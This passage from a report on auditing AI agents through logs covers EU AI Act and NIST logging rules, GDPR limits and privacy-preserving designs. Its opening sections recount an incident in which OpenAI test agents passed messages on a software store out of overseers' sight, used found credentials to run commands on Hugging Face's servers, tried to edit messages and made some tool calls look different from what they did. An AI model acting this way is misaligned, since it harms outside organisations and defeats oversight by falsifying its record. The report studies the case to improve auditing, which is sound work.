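Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" without naming who ran it. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that OpenAI disclosed who ran it five days later. By the measures above, Hugging Face had a detailed record of the calls but not the correct principal.

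Each company had part of the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the outside account and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face then reported that it had found the address of OpenAI's software store and the same outside account in its investigation. The companies were able to connect the two cases a week after the attack ended, using three details that each had held separately.

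OpenAI had earlier warnings. After an alert on 27 June, responders linked unusual network activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the messages mattered. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. So a company can have the right log entries, and even connect some of them, without its decision-makers learning what they mean. A planted test should therefore continue until the auditor's findings reach the person who would have to act on them.

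The meaning of "correct principal" is also unclear in this case. OpenAI started the agents and gave them their exercises, but many of their later instructions came from other agents. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents may have treated those messages as instructions. The records can show who sent a request without showing whose authority the agent acted on. The planner of a planted test can avoid this problem by writing down the principal of each call beforehand.

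### How long it took

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. After the first visit, they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because the full copy of the message board had arrived late on the final day. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

Most of that paid for AI models to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the three investigators could check only some of it by hand. One model missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Their main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but say they might not have noticed.

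### What the investigators could not establish

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents made a tool call appear to do something other than what it did, so the record was false from the start. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious experiments, but they can't rule out subtler ones. Hash chains would not have helped, because a chain protects any entry added to it, including a false one.

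They also couldn't be certain that the message board was intact. They found agents that tried to delete or edit messages, but none that succeeded. However, agents had gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere, but OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the software store, and Wijk and colleagues think only a small minority went through other services.

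They also didn't learn why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. They think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they didn't check the ends of those transcripts.

### How far the reports agree

Both reports say that two models took part and that an unreleased research model did most of the work. They also agree on the main dates. Agents set up the new message board on 8 July, found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The attack ended on 13 July, the date of the last action that Hugging Face recovered.

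According to OpenAI, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them to the board, but Wijk and colleagues write that it found two working ones. The agent may have tested only some of the 14, but that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, which suggests that it had confirmed access for all of them.

The agreement between the reports is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. OpenAI chose and supplied the data for the joint report and could remove confidential information from it. OpenAI also used the METR and Redwood work in its own analysis. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims, but they took some technical details of the attack from timelines by OpenAI and Hugging Face. The matching credentials, address and outside account are stronger evidence, since Hugging Face found them in its own records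 before it knew whose agents were responsible.

### Which parts of the test have results?

The Hugging Face investigations measured how completely records covered the agents' activity and how accurately investigators could reconstruct times. They also show how much time and money one reconstruction took. All of these results come from a single incident, and its transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, were much fuller than most firms would have.

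The test with planted jobs is a proposal. Precision and recall over pairs are standard measures in research on matching records, but the figures of 85% and 58% come from an invented example and don't show how well real auditors do. The message tracing by Wijk and colleagues is close to a test of recall, because they counted how many writers they could find. It wasn't designed to measure how often an investigator would connect an agent to something it hadn't done, the error that would harm the two receptionists.

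Message tracing also starts from messages somebody has already found. If an agent had left no message on the board and no transcript in the collection, checking the sample of 100 could not have shown that it was missing. With planted jobs, the answer key would still list that agent's calls.

A firm can copy the tracing method before it plants any jobs. For example, it could pick 100 emails at random from the mail server's log and try to find the request behind each one in the application's log.

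## What do law and privacy allow an auditor to keep and combine?

Tests like these may show that an auditor could reconstruct more jobs if the firm kept more text, for longer, in one place. The law requires some firms to keep logs. But a log of what people ask an AI system is also a record about those people, and privacy law limits what a firm can keep and combine.

### Which systems need logs under the EU AI Act?

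The EU's AI Act requires logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others come under Annex I because they are part of products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An assistant that books coaches belongs to neither group, but the logging requirement would probably apply if the clerk's firm also used it to rank job applicants.

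According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It must cover events that are relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or has changed substantially
- monitoring the system once it is on the market
- monitoring how it operates in use

The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in CCTV footage. Those logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The input is required only when there is a match. If an officer searches for the same face every day for a month and never finds it, the thirty entries could meet this minimum without showing that all the searches were for one person.

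### Does Article 12 require entries to be linkable?

Article 12 doesn't mention sessions, traces or any identifier that entries must share. A company could therefore argue that a separate, complete entry for each call is enough.

But Article 12 also requires a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. Suppose a manager makes three separate calls to a hiring assistant, removing applicants with a career gap, then those who want part-time hours, then those who can't travel. Each filter may have a reason, but together they could exclude most parents of young children. If nobody can join the three entries, the log doesn't help anyone identify that risk, which is one of its purposes under Article 12. This stricter reading, that related entries must be joinable, is fairly convincing for a system designed to work through several calls, and less so for one that assesses a single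 X-ray at a time.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related argument that logs of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many failures come from confusion about who is responsible for what. It proposes also logging when authority passes from one party to another, when a person checks the work, and who owns the final decision. These fields would help when a clerk says that the agent made the bookings, but they wouldn't necessarily connect three sessions on three days. The paper's interpretation of the law isn't binding. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 12, which could settle the question.

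### How long must a firm keep the logs?

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the system's logs for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which may not be the company that runs the underlying model (definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*). The sixth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer than six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can override the minimum.

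An auditor can work out how long the logs need to last:

```
retention needed = time from first call to last call
                 + time from last call to investigation
```

The clerk made the three bookings over two days, from 28 to 30 September. If the auditor starts six weeks after the last one, the firm needs 44 days of logs. With 43 days, the coach entry is gone, and the room and the lunch come to £350, well within the £500 limit. Six months of logs would easily cover the outing, but they would never contain all of a task that took eight months.

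Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control, so neither requires it to obtain a tool supplier's log. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, may help a little. It restates a rule that the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An auditor could check whether that agreement covers trace identifiers. The rule exempts publicly available tools that are free and open-source.

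None of these logging duties applies yet. The Omnibus didn't change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it set the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private firm that bought a hiring system in mid-2027 might use it for years without any logging duty under the Act.

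The EU's AI Office can order a company to keep data the office needs to assess compliance, but only for systems the office supervises directly, such as those built into very large online platforms. The order can't recover log entries the company has already deleted.

Keeping the logs also doesn't settle who is responsible for what they record. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the AI Act classifies risks but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority.

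### NIST's audit controls

The NIST catalogue that requires evidence against false denials also has a family of controls on audit logs. *Audit and Accountability (AU)* contains all 56 controls and enhancements in the family and comes from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Four of these matter most for a split task. NIST groups systems by impact, the harm a security failure could do.

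| Control | What it requires | Where it applies by default | What it would do for the outing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-3 | Basic facts in every entry | All systems | Show who made each booking |
| AU-6(3) | Correlation of records across different stores | Moderate and high impact | Bring the firm's logs together |
| AU-10 | Non-repudiation | High impact | Prove who made each booking |
| AU-14 | The ability to record or view a user's whole session | None | Show the clerk's next session in full |

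The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE AU-3* lists what every log entry must establish: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people or things involved. NIST's discussion of AU-3, in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, mentions user and process identifiers but none for a session or task. An entry can therefore satisfy AU-3 and still be hard to link to other records.

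The correlation control goes further than the AI Act because it explicitly tells organisations to analyse records from different stores together. However, it doesn't specify a shared identifier, and its stated aim is awareness across one organisation, which leaves out the coach company's log. The U.S. Department of Education's *Audit and Accountability Standards* (2025) assigns non-repudiation only to high-impact systems, and an office booking tool is unlikely to be one.

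Session audit comes closest to what an auditor of split tasks wants, but *AU-14 Session Audit* requires organisations to consult lawyers when developing and using it. Open Security Architecture reproduces NIST's advice to turn it on in well-defined situations, such as when an organisation suspects a specific person. If the firm began to suspect the clerk after the lunch booking, it could record the next session but not the three that had already ended.

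### Government guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate, with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, has published guidance on AI agents. In one of its scenarios, several agents with narrow jobs work together to approve payments or update records. When something goes wrong, the fragmented logs make it hard to tell which decision caused the error. The agencies warn that separate logs rarely give full visibility and that tools may operate where an organisation doesn't monitor them.

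It recommends a unified audit log for all interactions between agents, a separate identity for each agent, and a record of who delegated authority to whom. It also recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. These measures would make the outing much easier to reconstruct if one agent had divided the work among helpers. They would help less if a clerk had opened three chats, because the guidance doesn't explain how to decide that separate requests belong to one task.

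Mutual transport layer security, in which both ends of a connection prove who they are, does not prove afterwards which end wrote a message, although the agencies advise agents to use it "to ensure non-repudiation". Once connected, both ends hold the same encryption keys, so the coach company could have made up any message in its own stored copy. Signed requests, which the agencies also recommend for authorised commands, are better evidence.

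The guidance is voluntary. It calls for comprehensive logs and monitoring of prompts, tool calls, and agents' memory and internal reasoning, which raises privacy concerns.

### Joining entries reveals private facts too

The evidence that reveals a split task can also reveal personal facts that the auditor has no need to know. Suppose 1 clerk in 50 is pregnant, and one clerk's log contains four independent entries, such as a question about parental leave, that are each three times as likely to come from a pregnant clerk as from any other clerk. By Bayes' rule, the four entries together raise the probability that the clerk is pregnant from 2% to 62%. If 1 task in 10,000 is harmful, four entries of the same strength would raise the probability that a task is harmful to only 0.8%.

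Private facts are usually much more common than serious misuse, so a joined log will often reveal them sooner. It will also reveal them about everyone in the log, although few people, if any, will have split a harmful task. This is a good reason not to give many people access to joined logs, but a weaker reason not to join a few entries after something has gone wrong.

### What the GDPR allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies to personal data in the logs that the AI Act requires. Two of its principles directly affect whether and how records can be linked. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for a specified purpose and not use it for an incompatible one. Data minimisation means that it should process only the data necessary for that purpose. The GDPR also forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose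 requires.

If the firm told its staff that it logs AI use to investigate errors and misuse, it could probably combine the records of the clerk's three bookings after the outing went over budget. Searching the same logs for staff who seemed to be looking for another job would be much harder to justify.

Neither principle bans linking records, but the firm has to show why it needs each kind of data. The test with planted jobs could provide evidence. If an auditor found 85% of true pairs using only user codes and trace identifiers, and 87% after adding full prompts, the firm would have a weak case for storing everybody's prompts. If adding the prompts raised the figure from 40% to 85%, its case would be much stronger.

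Firms must keep the logs required by Article 12 of the AI Act for at least six months, but this rule doesn't give them a legal reason to keep every prompt that might be useful one day. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

### Zero-retention contracts

Some customers sign a zero-retention contract with the AI provider. Intruders and courts then can't obtain their prompts from the provider, but auditors can't either. If the clerk's firm has such a contract and its application redacts prompts and tool inputs, the text of the clerk's requests may not exist anywhere. The suppliers will still know what they sold, and the application's metadata will still show that the clerk used three booking tools.

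OpenAI still offers zero retention for its most capable models, while Anthropic requires the text from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days. A provider that keeps no text could still store a smaller record, such as a running suspicion score for each account. The score would miss tasks in which every call looks harmless, and an auditor who later wanted to know why it had risen would have no text to read.

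### Secrets in the log

The Australian guidance notes that agent systems bring together users' prompts, an organisation's documents and the API keys for its tools, which makes them attractive targets. A content log can collect all of these in one place. Any stored copy of the GTG-1002 attackers' sessions, for example, would contain the credentials they stole from other organisations.

A firm can replace each password or key with a keyed hash, which is a hash computed using a secret key, before it stores an entry. An auditor can then see that two calls used the same password without learning what it was, and an outsider without the secret key can't test guesses. But the software first has to detect the password, and if it checks one entry at a time, it may miss a password split across two entries.

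### Delete early, but keep what looks suspicious

A firm could delete most sessions after 30 days and keep those that a monitor flagged for a year. This protects most users fairly well, but it has the same weakness as per-event review. If the monitor flagged only the lunch, the coach and room sessions would be deleted after 30 days, and an auditor who looked later would see the £160 lunch but could not detect the overspend.

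OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation had the same weakness. It would be better if a flag on one session preserved all recent records from the same user and from anyone who used the same files. The firm would still lose records from tasks that began more than 30 days before the first flag, and from tasks that were never flagged.

### Replace names with codes

The firm could also replace "clerk07" in its logs with a code and store the list of names elsewhere. The auditor could link the three bookings by their code and ask for the name only if the total was over the limit. Under the GDPR, this is pseudonymisation, and the data remain personal data for the firm because it can match the code to the name. The text of a prompt may also identify the clerk.

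A code that never changes allows somebody to build up a profile over years. The firm can prevent this by issuing new codes every 30 days, but this will split some tasks between two codes. If a task's first and last calls are 2 days apart, the chance that the code changes between them is 2/30, or 1 in 15. If the calls are 20 days apart, the chance is 2 in 3.

Even permanent codes wouldn't connect the clerk with two colleagues who each booked one part of the outing. They also wouldn't match the codes another company used for the same people.

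### Restrict who can read the log

A firm can keep a full log but require two people to approve each search, and it can record what the auditor looks at. Because the log is complete, this works well when the auditor already has a lead, such as an unpaid invoice or a complaint. It works badly for tasks that nobody suspects, because the auditor needs a reason to search and may find that reason only by searching. If departments control separate logs, each may also refuse a search because the records it holds look ordinary.

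Restricting access doesn't reduce how much data a successful intruder could take, so it makes most sense when the text is also deleted early.

### Analyse groups instead of people

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read individual conversations. A model extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. A model then describes each group, leaving out private details, and the system discards groups that are too small. Analysts see the descriptions of the remaining groups.

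This can reveal some misuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic reported that Clio found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no individual conversation broke the company's rules. Clio was well suited to this case because the accounts repeated the same kind of request many times.

It would almost certainly miss the outing. The coach booking would go into a group with thousands of other travel requests, the room and lunch bookings would go into other groups, and no description would show that one clerk had made all three. A rare task is also likely to fall below the minimum group size. Anthropic has a version for safety investigations whose results only authorised staff can see, but it excluded some customers with zero-retention agreements.

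### Who could see a task spread over several companies?

If the clerk books the coach through one AI company's model and the lunch through another's, the firm can see both halves only if the clerk used its application for both. A cloud platform or other intermediary that passes requests to several models might also see both, if it keeps the text and its contract allows it to look. If the clerk used two personal accounts, perhaps only the clerk can see both.

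The police or a court might obtain records from both companies, but they would first need to know which companies to ask. The AI Office can also copy a company's records during an inspection, but the Omnibus lets it use information it collects this way only for the purposes of the AI Act.

NIST's catalogue includes a control, AU-16, on coordinating audit information between organisations. The organisations choose the method, and somebody still has to persuade the other company to take part.

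### What AI developers share

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends working with major AI developers and governments to compile threat information, and refers readers to a guide to such cooperation published by CISA, the US cyber security agency. AI companies also publish reports on misuse they have found, although the agencies say industry reports focus more on misuse of platforms than on threats specific to agents.

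These arrangements are useful when a company already knows that something is wrong and can warn others about a stolen API key, a network address or a method of attack. If a user splits a task between two companies, each may see only ordinary requests and so have nothing to report. Sending all ordinary requests to a competitor, in case some are part of a split task, would breach most customers' confidentiality terms and would be very hard to justify under the GDPR.

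Companies could share less data by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. If two AI companies each had a million customers and 100,000 people used both, the method would give them 100,000 names, nearly all of people who like to have two models. It could be more useful if one company entered only a short list of accounts it was already investigating.

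OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two cases by a similar comparison of details, but Hugging Face already knew that it had been attacked.
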